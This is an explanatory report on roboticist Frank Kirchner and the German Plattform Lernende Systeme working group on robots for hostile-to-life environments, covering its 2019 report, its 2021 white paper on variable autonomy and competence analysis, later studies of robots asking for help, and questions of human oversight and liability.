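# Frank Kirchner and the Plattform Lernende Systeme working group on robots in hostile-to-life environments

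## What was the working group, and what was Frank Kirchner's part in it?

Frank Kirchner is a roboticist who heads the Robotics Innovation Center of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) in Bremen and holds the chair of robotics at the University of Bremen. From 2017 to 2022 he co-led a working group on robots for hostile-to-life environments, such as the deep sea, outer space or contaminated ground, where conditions endanger people or heavily burden them. His co-leader was Jürgen Beyerer, who directs the Fraunhofer Institute of Optronics, System Technologies and Image Exploitation (IOSB) and is a professor at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). The group belonged to the Plattform Lernende Systeme ("Learning Systems Platform"), Germany's expert platform for artificial intelligence. The group's two main publications are a report of May 2019 and a white paper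 of January 2021. In the white paper, five authors from the group proposed variable autonomy, meaning that a robot's freedom to act alone should change as it works, depending on what it can do at that moment.

Kirchner knew two of these environments, the sea and space, from his own work. According to his official DFKI biography, *Prof. Dr. Dr. h.c. Frank Kirchner*, he studied computer science and neurobiology in Bonn, researched autonomous robots at Northeastern University in Boston in cooperation with MIT and NASA, and took up the Bremen chair in 2002. He specialises in robots whose movement follows biological models. In 2010 he co-founded an institute for maritime technologies at the University of Bremen, and since 2017 he has chaired the robotics programme committee of the German space agency.

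### The platform and its forerunner

The federal research ministry founded the platform in 2017 at the suggestion of acatech, Germany's academy of engineering sciences, and an earlier expert forum on autonomous systems. Research minister Johanna Wanka had announced it in May of that year, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Innovation boost through artificial intelligence*. The ministry wanted research and application to work together more closely and to clarify how learning systems can be useful to people, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *BMBF launches Platform for Learning Systems*. The platform has about 200 members from science, business, government and civil society, a steering committee, seven working groups and a managing office at acatech in Munich.

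Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Designing AI* describes the platform as an "independent broker" that promotes public dialogue and cooperation in research. The platform also aims to make Germany a leading supplier of learning systems. The description overstates its independence, because the platform is a project of the ministry, and the minister co-chaired its steering committee. The heads of DFKI and the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, the parent organisations of the working group's two leaders, also sat on that committee. These ties are relevant to the group's advice, which included research infrastructure for institutes to run and targeted state support for underwater and firefighting robotics. Several members of the group do this kind of work. Their interests don't make the group's technical judgements wrong.

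The group's subject and many of its members came from the expert forum, which ran from 2015 to 2017. The forum was one of eight under the Hightech-Forum, which advised the federal government on its innovation strategy, and it had six subgroups. Beyerer led the fourth, on hostile environments. The interim report, Hightech-Forum's *Fachforum autonome Systeme* (2016), and the final report, Hightech-Forum's *Fachforum Autonome Systeme* (April 2017), both name him as the subgroup's leader.

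Kirchner's role in the forum is less clear. The forum thanked him in 2016 as one of many supporting experts and listed him in 2017 among its own experts, but neither time assigned him to a subgroup. Given his field, he probably worked with Beyerer. He could equally have helped the subgroup on enabling technologies under Wolfgang Wahlster, then head of DFKI; the interim report cites a 2015 text by Wahlster and Kirchner.

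Igor Tchouchenkov of Fraunhofer IOSB, who coordinated the fourth subgroup's text in 2016, later co-wrote the white paper. Michael Gustmann of the nuclear emergency service, Hauke Speth of Dortmund's fire and rescue institute, Jeronimo Dzaack of Atlas Elektronik and Alin Albu-Schäffer of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) all supported the forum and then joined the working group. Some ideas carried over too. The interim report contains an early version of the three types of environment that the group later used, and the Hightech-Forum called in its final report for degrees of autonomy that people can adapt to the situation. The 2021 proposal therefore had a history of about five years among much the same people.

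### What the group meant by its terms

The group defined its terms in Plattform Lernende Systeme's 2019 report *Lernende Systeme in lebensfeindlichen Umgebungen* ("Learning systems in hostile-to-life environments"). A learning system is a machine, robot or piece of software that uses models and data to carry out tasks on its own, without necessarily being programmed for every step. It can keep learning in operation, improving its initial models and adding new skills.

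An autonomous system is a machine or robot that is given a goal and reaches it by itself, in a way that suits the situation. It senses its surroundings, works out a suitable action in real time and carries it out through actuators, the motors and other parts that move it. It chooses how to reach the goal, whereas an automated system, as the Hightech-Forum uses the term, runs through a fixed sequence of actions that it cannot change.

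An autonomous system is also a learning system if it has to learn in order to adapt its actions, but a learning system need not be autonomous. An intelligent prosthesis, the group's example, learns but is deliberately left under its wearer's control. The group uses the term learning systems in hostile environments for machines that are to some degree both autonomous and able to learn, with hardware built for dirt, heat, pressure or radiation.

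The environments themselves fall into three types:

1. Places where strain and danger grow with the length of the stay, such as contaminated or radioactive areas, high altitudes, shallow water, heat, cold and extreme noise.
2. Places that people can enter only with special protective equipment, such as space, deep water, extreme heat and, again, contaminated areas.
3. Places where any stay carries an unacceptably high risk, such as buildings in danger of collapse or explosion, crisis and war zones, and special police operations.

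This scheme ranks environments by their danger to people, so it is less useful for judging how hard a place is for a robot. Machines on the seabed and in orbit both fall under the second type, for example, but face quite different problems of movement and communication. Contaminated ground appears under two types because the level of contamination determines whether a person needs a time limit or a protective suit. The scheme is good enough for the group's purpose because it shows where replacing a person is most valuable, though it doesn't specify how much the robot can do alone.

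### Members and civilian scope

Besides its two leaders, the group had fifteen members in 2019. Nine came from universities and research institutes, including DLR, KIT and the universities of Bonn, Freiburg and Würzburg. Four came from companies: the naval technology supplier Atlas Elektronik, the ROSEN Technology and Research Center, the engineering firm ICP, and Imsimity. The other two came from organisations that send people into danger. Speth represented the Dortmund fire institute, and Gustmann represented Kerntechnischer Hilfsdienst (KHG), the service that German nuclear operators keep for accidents. Officials from the research ministry's units for artificial intelligence and for civil security research attended as guests.

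The group had strong expertise in building robots and some direct knowledge of using them. It had no member from a law faculty or an ethics institute, although it dealt with liability and with moral dilemmas in rescue work. For ethics, the white paper draws on guidance that other experts on the platform had written.

In both publications, the group considered only civilian scenarios and left out military use, but the boundary between the two is not clear-cut. The group's own list of hostile environments includes war zones. Atlas Elektronik's underwater robot SeaCat, which the Hightech-Forum presented in 2016 as an example for this field, can inspect wind turbines but also detect mines and help protect harbours. One of the two market studies the group cited in 2019 for the potential of such machines covers unmanned ground vehicles for combat support as well as for firefighting.

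The group recognised the risk of misuse, and in the 2019 report it distinguished three cases: a system causes a nuisance, it breaks a rule without directly endangering anyone, or its user means it to endanger people or property. Machines that learn carry a further risk, because a user or a hacker can teach them unwanted behaviour, on purpose or by accident. The group suggested regulation together with technical locks. One such lock is geofencing, which restricts a machine to permitted locations and could keep a civilian robot out of a war zone. Another is a set of explicit rules that both people and the machine can interpret and that the system's own software enforces. The group conceded that such measures make misuse harder but cannot rule it out. The civilian restriction thus describes what the group chose to discuss and does not stop anyone from using the results differently. In 2021,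 according to DFKI, Kirchner joined a committee of the national academy Leopoldina on the handling of security-relevant research.

### Who wrote what

The 2019 report names the whole group as its author, with Beyerer and Kirchner as leaders, and credits no chapter to an individual. The platform presented it at KIT on 6 June 2019. Beyerer speaks for the group in the press release, Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Einsatzkräfte schützen* (2019), which names Kirchner as joint leader and scientific contact but does not quote him.

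*Kompetent im Einsatz* ("Competent in Action"), the white paper, lists five authors: Beyerer, Thomas Deserno (a specialist in medical informatics from Braunschweig), Sirko Straube of DFKI, Tchouchenkov, and Armin Wedler of DLR. Kirchner is not among them. They wrote it in discussion with the rest of the group. Straube led the project and worked at Kirchner's institute, the Robotics Innovation Center. Kirchner very probably knew the text and broadly supported it, but no passage can be assigned to him. The safest description of his part is that he co-led the group that produced the paper and that a member of his staff managed its writing.

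His term ended in 2022, when the platform changed the leadership of its working groups. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) announced the new teams on 22 September in its notice *Platform Lernende Systeme* (2022). Elsa Kirchner, of the University of Duisburg-Essen and DFKI, has co-chaired the seventh group since that month, according to DFKI's *Learning Systems Platform*. Beyerer stayed on as the other leader. The group is now called Learning Robotic Systems and has a wider remit. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Learning Robotic Systems* includes dangerous places as one field among several, along with wearable rehabilitation devices and cleaning robots. The membership list in Plattform Lernende Systeme's *WG 7* still includes Frank Kirchner, along with Straube, Gustmann, Speth and Dzaack.

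### What Kirchner said in his own name

Two sources are better than the group's papers for Kirchner's personal views. The earlier one, *Fragenkatalog für das Fachgespräch zum Thema „Künstliche Intelligenz“* (Kirchner, 2017), predates the platform. It is his written reply to seventeen questions that the Bundestag's committee on the digital agenda sent its experts before an expert discussion on artificial intelligence in March 2017.

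He expected the next technical step to be long-term autonomy, meaning robots with an episodic memory, a store of their own past experiences. He wrote that present systems in principle forget what they have learned once a task is over. Robots that kept this knowledge could use it in other tasks and pass it to other machines. He connected this to one-shot learning, the ability to learn from a single example, which researchers had pursued for decades without success. His "personal hypothesis" was that long-term autonomy would make one-shot learning possible, and that data-intensive methods would dominate until then. He offered no experiment to support it.

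Kirchner wrote that regulating technology region by region is like trying to stop water from running downhill. He did not see legislation as the way to prevent misuse and relied instead on a society's ethical firmness, which he thought depends mainly on education at home and at school. He admitted that this would take longer and be harder. The difficulty is that education works over decades, while a fire service has to know next year what its robot is allowed to do.

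Kirchner was sceptical about law but more accommodating on liability. He listed the options under discussion, which ranged from holding the manufacturer or keeper liable to making the systems themselves legal persons, but did not choose one. He expected the technology to arrive gradually, as cars had, so he wanted a legal framework to accompany it, with pragmatic solutions at the start and adjustments later.

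Asked what part artificial intelligence may play in political decisions, Kirchner replied that democracy and politics are human affairs that only people should settle. He said that no system at the time could replace a human expert adviser, and that it would be dangerous to let anyone persuade the public otherwise. He also complained that Germany had no national strategy for robotics and artificial intelligence, while Britain, France, Japan and the United States had had one for years. The German federal government published a strategy for artificial intelligence in November 2018.

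The second source, Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI versus Corona*, is a 2020 interview with Kirchner as head of the working group. He saw immediate uses for robots in hospitals, in fields short of harvest workers, and at oil platforms and offshore wind farms, where a partly autonomous underwater robot could stay connected to a specialist working from home. He also thought learning systems that predict the effect of measures such as contact restrictions might find patterns that classical models miss. They would need extensive data on how people move and meet, but data protection is an obstacle to getting it. He called this a dilemma and said that whether to create the conditions for such methods was a political decision, not one for scientists.

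Kirchner's sharpest criticism was of his own profession. He said that machine learning experts train in algorithms and typically know little about collecting and selecting data. In the natural sciences, he said, about half of a published study explains how the researchers obtained their data, and colleagues accept the results only if they accept that part. In his view, computing lacks this habit. He gave no source for the estimate of one half, but his criticism does not depend on it.

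His remedy was more research on learning from little data, through hybrid and long-term autonomous systems. He also saw this as Europe's answer to Chinese companies, which have access to far more data. The approach suits robots better than epidemic forecasting, because a robot can learn from a few dives without anyone's private information, while predicting infections across a city still requires knowing something about its residents.

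Kirchner probably influenced the group's papers, but these statements differ from them, mainly on law. The 2019 report also treats long-term autonomy and one-shot learning as open research problems. That is consistent with his influence, though the expert forum had also stressed long-term autonomy, so that idea was not his alone. Beyerer and colleagues want a legal framework that sets out for users what learning systems may and may not do in hostile environments, and they favour certification. In 2017 Kirchner expected little from legislation beyond a workable regime for liability. He may have changed his mind in the four years between, or left the point to his colleagues.

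## How does the group propose to decide how much a robot may do alone?

The 2021 white paper starts from the rule that robots should have as much autonomy as possible, with only as much human intervention as necessary. Beyerer and colleagues argue that the more a robot can do alone, the less often someone has to enter the danger zone. Autonomy also frees operators' attention, which matters because operators are few. A fire service searching a large, unstable building for injured people might want several robots inside at once, but an operator who steers one closely cannot look after the others. If each robot calls its operator only for problems it cannot solve, one person can run more of them.

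The group assumes that people have already settled the ethical and legal limits, and that these limits help determine what is "possible" and "necessary". The rule therefore gives little guidance until someone defines those two words, and the group spends most of the white paper trying to do that. How much autonomy a robot needs depends on where it works. A robot working on the seabed without a cable can barely communicate, so it needs high autonomy and fairly general skills. In a rescue, where speed matters most, a robot that does one well-defined part of the job alone may be more useful.

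### Control modes and fixed levels

In 2021 most robots in hostile environments were still largely remote-controlled, some with assistance functions. To describe the alternatives, the group uses a list of control modes from a 2018 report by a working group of the International Space Exploration Coordination Group, a forum of space agencies.

| Control mode | What the person does | What the robot does |
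|---|---|---|
| Haptic telepresence | Makes every decision and steers by hand, with touch feedback and high-resolution images | Follows continuous commands |
| Telemanipulation or teledriving | Makes every decision and steers by hand, using the data the robot sends back | Follows continuous commands |
| Scripted control | Makes the larger decisions and triggers preprogrammed movements | Regulates its own motion and force |
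| Supervisory control | Names the tasks and watches the results | Splits tasks into subtasks and carries them out |
| Autonomous decision-making | Sets one or more high-level goals | Also makes and evaluates its own decisions and deals with anomalies |

Shared control mixes remote and autonomous control. In space, the delay on the radio link limits which control modes are possible. All of them are possible if the delay is only milliseconds and there is enough bandwidth. A longer delay still allows supervision, but a delay of hours leaves only full autonomy.

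Engineers have also tried to rank autonomy in levels. The best-known scale, from the engineering association SAE International, covers driving. It has six levels, numbered zero to five. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) gives this number, but the white paper gives five. A person controls the driving up to level two, and the system takes over more and more from level three. In robotics research, Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers proposed a ten-level scale in 2014 that treats sensing, planning and acting separately, so it can describe a robot that does its own sensing while a person does the planning.

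The working group objects to choosing a level from such scales during development. Designers of cars and factory machines usually do this, fixing one level or two or three switchable ones. That suits road traffic, which mostly follows rules, and factories, where the surroundings are controlled. A mission in a disaster zone is irregular, and one extreme event can change it completely. The team often knows little about the place in advance and can hardly reach the machine to correct it. The group therefore argues that the degree of autonomy should change continuously while the robot is working.

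The group calls for autonomy that can be varied "continuously", but its own scheme has nine separate modes. This matters little, because being able to change mode during a mission is far more important than having an infinitely fine scale. Later researchers have dropped the requirement for continuous variation. In *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025), variable autonomy means only that control shifts between operator and robot in response to context, workload, mission phase or the robot's condition.

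### From the order to the result

If a rescue team orders a scout robot to map a damaged street, the robot must first relate the order to its internal models, goals and picture of the situation, which the group calls "understanding" the order. In some situations it must also check that the order came from an authorised person. Next it checks whether the task is permissible, asking the operator questions if necessary. It plans only after this check, testing whether it could manage each step without help. During execution it keeps checking whether it is able and allowed to continue, and afterwards it compares the result with the plan.

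The robot can ask for help at any of these points. It proposes a degree of autonomy that suits the kind of help it needs, and the operator chooses. For each stage, the group lists the abilities a robot needs to notice that something is wrong. To recognise that a task is beyond it, for example, the robot has to compare the skills the task requires with its own. To recognise that an action has failed, it has to compare its present state with the state it planned to reach. The group also includes the case in which a robot cannot assess its own results.

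The German workflow diagram obscures this sequence by labelling the box between understanding and planning *Zuverlässigkeit* (reliability), where the text describes *Zulässigkeit* (permissibility). The accompanying table makes the same substitution twice but uses the right word elsewhere, so it is almost certainly a slip. The official English summary, *Competent in use* (Beyerer), has "feasibility check" in the same box. Permissibility means that the robot may do the task, reliability that it does such tasks dependably, and feasibility that it can do this one. The difference matters because a task can be easy for the robot and still forbidden.

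When an operator takes over, the system can also learn from the episode, because the operator demonstrates in detail how to solve the problem. The group wants the system to record everything and a person to select the training data afterwards, since not every human intervention goes well.

### The competence analysis

Throughout the mission, someone or something has to judge whether the robot is able and permitted to do its current task alone. If the operator did this, it would take up the attention that the rule is meant to save. Beyerer and colleagues therefore place the check inside the robot. A component could continuously calculate the expected success of working alone, use the result to determine whether the robot needs help, and request it if so.

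Four inputs go into this competence analysis:

- the skills the task needs
- the skills the robot has
- the options for action open to it at the moment
- the restrictions that currently apply

The result places the robot on a scale of nine modes adapted from Beer, Fisk and Rogers: full teleoperation, assisted teleoperation, step-by-step execution, decision support, shared control with human initiative, shared control with robot initiative, control of execution, control of the sequence, and full autonomy. The operator's commands become more abstract along the scale, from steering signals to scripts, then subtasks, and finally goals.

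The group illustrates the idea with a scout robot that starts in flat, open country, where it moves freely and scans its surroundings. When it reaches an area of collapsed buildings, it is less competent, so its autonomy falls and the operator does more. Its autonomy can rise or fall again in later situations.

The example contains no numbers, so the calculation here uses illustrative ones. Let *p* be the robot's chance of success alone, *h* its chance with the operator's help, *L* the difference in value between success and failure, and *c* the value of the operator's time. Asking for help is worthwhile when (*h* − *p*) × *L* is greater than *c*, which means when *p* is below *h* − *c*/*L*. With *h* = 0.9, *L* = 10 and *c* = 1, the threshold is 0.8. The robot therefore carries on alone on open ground, where its chance of success is 0.95, but asks for help in the rubble, where its chance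 drops to 0.6.

Suppose the walls weaken the radio signal and the operator sees only a few blurred images. Help is worth less, so *h* falls to 0.65 and the threshold to 0.55. The robot should now continue alone at 0.6, although it is no better at climbing over rubble. Beyerer and colleagues write that high autonomy can be the better choice when the link rules out useful intervention, even if the human is more competent. But they also state that a lack of competence always means more human intervention, and none of the four inputs clearly covers the link or the operator. They suggest, as an option, comparing the robot's competence with the human's, using lists of what people and machines each do better. Judging by this arithmetic, that comparison should be central to the decision.

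### Why a weighted sum is not enough

In a figure, the white paper describes the analysis as a "weighted function" of the four inputs, but it gives no formula. The caption adds that the result does not rest on any single factor. This cannot be right in general, because a single factor decides the result in the paper's own example of a stuck robot. The robot has mastered the exploration of unknown terrain but cannot free itself. It has no real options left, so a person has to take over by remote control.

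Suppose the function averages three scores between 0 and 1: how well the robot's skills fit the task, how many options it has, and how far the rules allow it to act. The stuck robot scores 1, 0 and 1, an average of 0.67. A robot that moves with difficulty through rubble might score 0.5, 0.4 and 1, an average of 0.63, so it would receive less autonomy than the stuck robot. A robot that could easily enter a forbidden place would also average 0.67.

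Changing the weights does not solve the problem. If permission counts for 80 percent and the other two scores for 10 percent each, the forbidden action falls to 0.2, but the stuck robot rises to 0.9. Some inputs have to work as vetoes. Multiplying the scores would do this, because a single zero makes the product zero. Separate checks in a fixed order would be clearer, because the reason for a veto determines what should happen next. A stuck robot needs a remote driver, but a forbidden action remains forbidden even when a person is in control, so in that case the robot needs a decision or an order to stop.

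The rest of the white paper fits this reading better than the figure does. In the text, the group first compares skills with the task, then considers the robot's condition, and then asks whether the rules allow the action. Its guiding questions for planners also separate how independently a robot *may* do a task from how independently it *can*. The flaw is in the summary formula and is easy to fix, but an engineer who followed the figure literally would build an unsafe robot.

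### What robots can now estimate about themselves

Beyerer and colleagues admitted that most of the components they proposed did not yet exist. Robots of the time performed well in certain scenarios but had no built-in way to monitor their own competence, and people had few standard ways to judge it from outside. In the Plattform Lernende Systeme interview *AI in hazardous environments*, Beyerer also said that a robot's competence changes as it learns on the job, and that nobody had worked out how to measure such changes.

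Researchers have since implemented parts of the idea. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), a robot ran 100 simulations of a navigation task before starting and turned the results into a confidence statement on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) added a check during the task, in which the robot reassesses its chances of success when events differ enough from its prediction. This resembles the running analysis proposed in the white paper, though the researchers had not yet tested it on a physical robot.

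Many newer robot controllers are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions directly into motor commands. Self-assessment is harder for these models because they usually learn by imitating demonstrations, and, as *CalVLA* (2026) points out, imitation does not teach a model whether its behaviour will succeed. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that the models' confidence did not reliably match their success. Overconfidence is dangerous because the robot carries on when it should ask the operator, while too much caution wastes the operator's attention.

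Sun, Li and Tian's *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026) shows the cautious error in detail. They trained a small add-on to predict when a simulated robot arm would fail, using labels obtained by letting the arm continue several times from the same state and counting its successes. When the predicted need for help rose above a threshold, the arm called a stronger AI model, GPT-6 Astra, instead of a human. Over 200 trials, success rose from 95.5 to 97.5 percent, a gain of four trials that could be due to chance. The arm never failed without having called for help. But it called in 61 trials, and from the states in which it first called, it would have succeeded alone 77.6 percent of the time. On one set of easy tasks, that figure was almost 96 percent. Such needless calls would have interrupted a human helper. Sun and colleagues attribute them partly to training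 data that contained too many failures.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) tested a robot's requests for help with real people. Their software estimates how much progress a robot is likely to make alone and after human help, and uses both estimates to learn when an alert is worthwhile. They trained it on 134 simulated missions and then put it on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. Twenty people, mostly novices, each supervised three ten-minute explorations while also checking objects that the robot had detected. The robot sent no alerts in one session, followed a fixed rule in another (for example, sending an alert if it had moved less than four centimetres in twelve seconds), and used the learned method in the remaining one.

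| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot explored more while interrupting its operator less, as the group's rule requires. More than a third of the alerts still led to no progress, and the participants trusted the robot about equally in all three sessions. The test covered one environment and included few experienced operators. In simulation, the learned method also beat a simpler version that asked for help whenever the two estimates crossed set thresholds, much as the scout robot does in the worked example. The learned method probably did better because it also accounts for what happens later in the mission.

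Both this result and the earlier study that supplied the training data support treating the value of help as a central input. In that study, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), human intervention generally improved the robot's exploration in three of four scenarios. In the fourth, the robot did better alone, and some novices reduced its performance, so a robot in difficulty should not automatically hand over to whoever is at the controls.

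In a field test in a Swiss quarry, a high share of autonomy did not free much of the operator's attention, even with only four robots. Oberacker, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC*, had one main operator supervise a team of robots on a mock search for lunar resources. The operator could move each robot between three levels of autonomy: choosing its own objectives, carrying out a given task, and direct remote control. Water damage disabled one of the five robots before the final 40-minute mission. The other four completed 14 of 17 scientific measurements (82 percent) and worked autonomously for 86 percent of the time by the researchers' measure. The operator was still busy for 78 percent of the mission, with remote control (31 percent), monitoring (27 percent) and troubleshooting (20 percent). Oberacker and colleagues want to reduce the workload further for longer missions and suggest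 a second person for remote control.

Probably because of a software fault, the wheeled Husky robot recorded itself as planning for 81 percent of the test mission, when it was often taking measurements. A competence analysis based on such a record would be wrong however good its formula. The robots chose their objectives by a weighted sum of rewards and penalties, and discarded any objective with a negative total. A robot that cannot do a type of task receives no reward for it, so even a small penalty for distance rules the task out. If the robot can do the task, distance and other obstacles rule it out only when their penalties outweigh the reward.

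In *iAm.md*, Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues (2026) study an idea close to the white paper's comparison of skills needed with skills present. They gave an AI agent that controls a simulated robot a written description of the robot's body and functions, including a list of what the robot cannot determine. For instance, a completed gripper movement shows only that the fingers reached their position. The robot has no sensor to detect whether it is still holding the object, so the description lists this as unknown. With the description, the agent succeeded in 4 of 10 grasps and completed the task in 50 minutes. Without it, the agent failed in all 19 attempts and ran out of time after 110 minutes. This was a single run, and it tested whether such a description helps a robot do a task. It did not test whether the robot correctly refuses a task it cannot do.

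The systems of Jiang, Sun, Guarino and Oberacker assess whether a robot can do something, or whether help would be worthwhile, but not whether the robot is allowed to do it. Under *ARC* (2026), a proposed set of rules for deployed robots, people set those limits in advance. *ARC* defines six levels of autonomy and caps a robot's level according to the kind of human contact involved. A robot that physically assists people may do at most single tasks under live supervision, and the cap is even lower for clinical actions. If a robot no longer meets the conditions of its approval, it drops a level automatically. These caps act as vetoes, which the weighted function lacks. They are also much easier to build than the component Beyerer and colleagues wanted, which would recognise legal and ethical problems by itself during a mission.

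## Can a human keep the final say, and who is liable for harm?

Variable autonomy moves control back and forth between robot and operator, but Beyerer and colleagues describe the two as a single human-machine system with a person at its head. This person defines the mission, can intervene at any time, makes the final decision in cases of doubt and bears the responsibility. The role therefore requires problem-solving ability and ethical, sometimes also legal, competence.

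They concede that a more intelligent machine could in principle fill this role, and that a hierarchy of machines could pass difficult decisions upwards. They reject the idea for now because no machine is competent enough and no ethical or legal framework exists for putting one in charge. Earlier texts from the same circle made stronger claims with less argument. The Hightech-Forum wrote in 2017 that people will never want to transfer responsibility for grave decisions entirely to autonomous systems. In its 2019 report, Plattform Lernende Systeme called it undeniable that people will remain irreplaceable as rescuers and decision-makers. The 2021 version is better because anyone can check whether its two reasons still hold.

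The claim about competence has weakened since then. Sun and colleagues' simulated robot arm, which calls a stronger AI model for help, is a small version of the hierarchy described in the white paper. However, that model only helps with handling objects, which is a different task from choosing between casualties. The point about the framework holds up better. A machine cannot compensate a victim or answer to an inquiry, so somebody has to be responsible even if the machine decides well. That doesn't mean they must make every hard decision during the mission, since a hospital is also responsible for devices that nobody steers by hand.

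### The robot that cannot carry everyone

In the white paper's example, a rescue robot finds several injured people in a danger zone and cannot carry them all. The robot should leave the choice to the incident command, which decides by recognised criteria. One software component has to recognise that the situation calls for an ethical judgement and alert the command at once. Another should detect legal problems, for example with privacy, property or liability, wherever planners expect them. Beyerer and colleagues consider both components indispensable but admit that they still need a good deal of research.

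Choosing whom to carry first is triage, the sorting of casualties by urgency, and emergency services already have procedures for it. In 2019 the group misleadingly called such cases trolley dilemmas, after the thought experiment about a runaway tram that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. The Hightech-Forum had also listed some ground rules, which put people before animals and property and, where injuries are unavoidable, require the system to keep the risk low and not discriminate against any group. The commander can use these procedures and rules to make the choice, but noticing that there is a choice may be harder.

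Suppose the robot can carry one person and sees two. Software that compares the number of casualties with the robot's capacity could raise the alarm. But if the second person is lying in the next room, the robot finds one casualty, has room for one, and leaves. The software detects no conflict, although the second person may have needed help more urgently. Whoever planned the search route had already partly decided whom the robot would rescue, perhaps without realising it. The command would have to consider this beforehand, when it decides where to search first and whether the robot should finish searching before it carries anyone out.

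The white paper also leaves open what the robot does while it waits for an answer. Standing still delays help for everyone, but if the robot starts helping the nearest person, it has chosen whom to help before a human has answered. The command needs to set a default before the mission, because if the radio link breaks, no answer will arrive and the default will determine what the robot does.

### When the link is slow or missing

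The group advises keeping a robot's autonomy high when the communication link is poor, but this contradicts its statement that the human can intervene at any time. Beyerer makes both claims in one interview, Plattform Lernende Systeme's *3 Questions for Jürgen Beyerer*. He says robots in some environments can only act autonomously because communication fails or takes too long, then concludes that humans must always be able to take control if they think it necessary.

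The two claims are compatible only if "final say" covers several powers that need different links.

| Link | Take over the controls | Stop the robot | Set goals and limits beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and stable radio, as at a well-equipped rescue site | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acoustic link in the deep sea | No | Yes, within seconds | Yes |
| Radio link to Mars | No | Only after minutes | Yes |
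| No link | No | No | Yes |

Sound travels through water at roughly 1,500 metres a second, so a signal from the surface reaches a robot 6,000 metres down in about four seconds. The main obstacle there is the low data rate of acoustic links, which rules out steering by live video but is enough for a stop command of a few bytes. On Mars, a stop command can arrive too late to prevent a fall.

When a robot has no link to its operators, their final say is limited to what they set before departure: the goal, the forbidden actions and the conditions for breaking off. The underwater scenario in the 2019 report already works much like this. A robot inspects the foundations of an offshore wind turbine alone, with only occasional human contact. If it cannot repair some damage, it requests a specialised robot, either directly or after staff approve. Operators could use such approvals more deliberately,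 letting the robot inspect freely but requiring permission before any irreversible action. This is still weaker control than the white paper's wording implies, because nobody can correct a bad instruction until the robot next makes contact.

### When the operator has stopped watching

Even with a perfect link, an operator needs situational awareness to take over, meaning up-to-date knowledge of what is happening around the robot. Beyerer and colleagues therefore want a component that always has the necessary information ready in a suitable form. They also propose "interpreter" modules, because a robot's internal models can differ greatly from how people picture a situation. The 2019 report adds immersive control stations, which show an expert the scene from the robot's position.

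Better displays solve only part of the problem, because the operator's attention is limited. The group expects that, for the foreseeable future, people will have to be able to watch disaster-relief robots constantly and step in promptly. But it also wants one person to run several robots, and a person running five cannot watch each of them constantly.

Psychologists knew of this conflict long before 2021. Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). More automation improved routine performance, but people coped worse when the automation failed. They coped worst when the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions, as a robot does at the upper end of the white paper's scale.

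Drivers can take many seconds to resume control from an automated vehicle. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A robot operator probably needs longer, because a driver sits in the vehicle and sees the road, while the operator has to make sense of a ruin through a camera.

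The robot trials of 2026 test this only in part. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, even the learned method sent an alert about every 56 seconds, so the operators had little time to lose track. The operator in the Swiss quarry was busy for most of the mission. Neither trial tested an operator who gets a call from a robot after ignoring it for an hour.

Beyerer's answer is to have the robot itself call for help. He grants in the Plattform Lernende Systeme interview that even an experienced operator cannot always recognise a complex problem and intervene in time. An invented example supports him. Suppose a robot reports 90 out of 100 serious errors and its busy operator spots a fifth of the ten it misses, so eight go unnoticed. If the robot reported 95, four would go unnoticed. If the operator instead spotted two fifths of the errors the robot missed, six would.

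Better self-assessment is therefore a reasonable research priority. But an operator who checks the robot only when it raises an alarm is not an independent safeguard, because the human's final say then depends on that alarm. Current robot controllers often produce high confidence estimates when they are about to fail.

### Who pays

In March 2018 an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software failed to classify her correctly, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. That driver had neglected the task, but the white paper's statement that the human bears the responsibility could put similar blame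 on a robot operator who was waiting for an alarm that never came.

The group saw the problem but proposed no liability rule of its own. In the 2019 report, Plattform Lernende Systeme asked who is liable if a self-learning robot causes damage, how to insure against it, and who is responsible when people and robots act together in risky situations. It called for independent certification and for robots to log their decisions in a form people can interpret, so that investigators can reconstruct a mission. The white paper added that certification could examine insurance and liability questions in advance, along with procedures for breaking off a mission safely. A log may show that the alarm failed, but neither logs nor certificates determine whether the manufacturer, owner or operator pays.

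The European Union has since answered part of the question with a new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable for defective products whether or not they were at fault, as before, but the directive now expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence. The manufacturer can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. In December 2025 the German cabinet adopted a bill to implement the directive, which would replace the Product Liability Act of 1989 with a new one.

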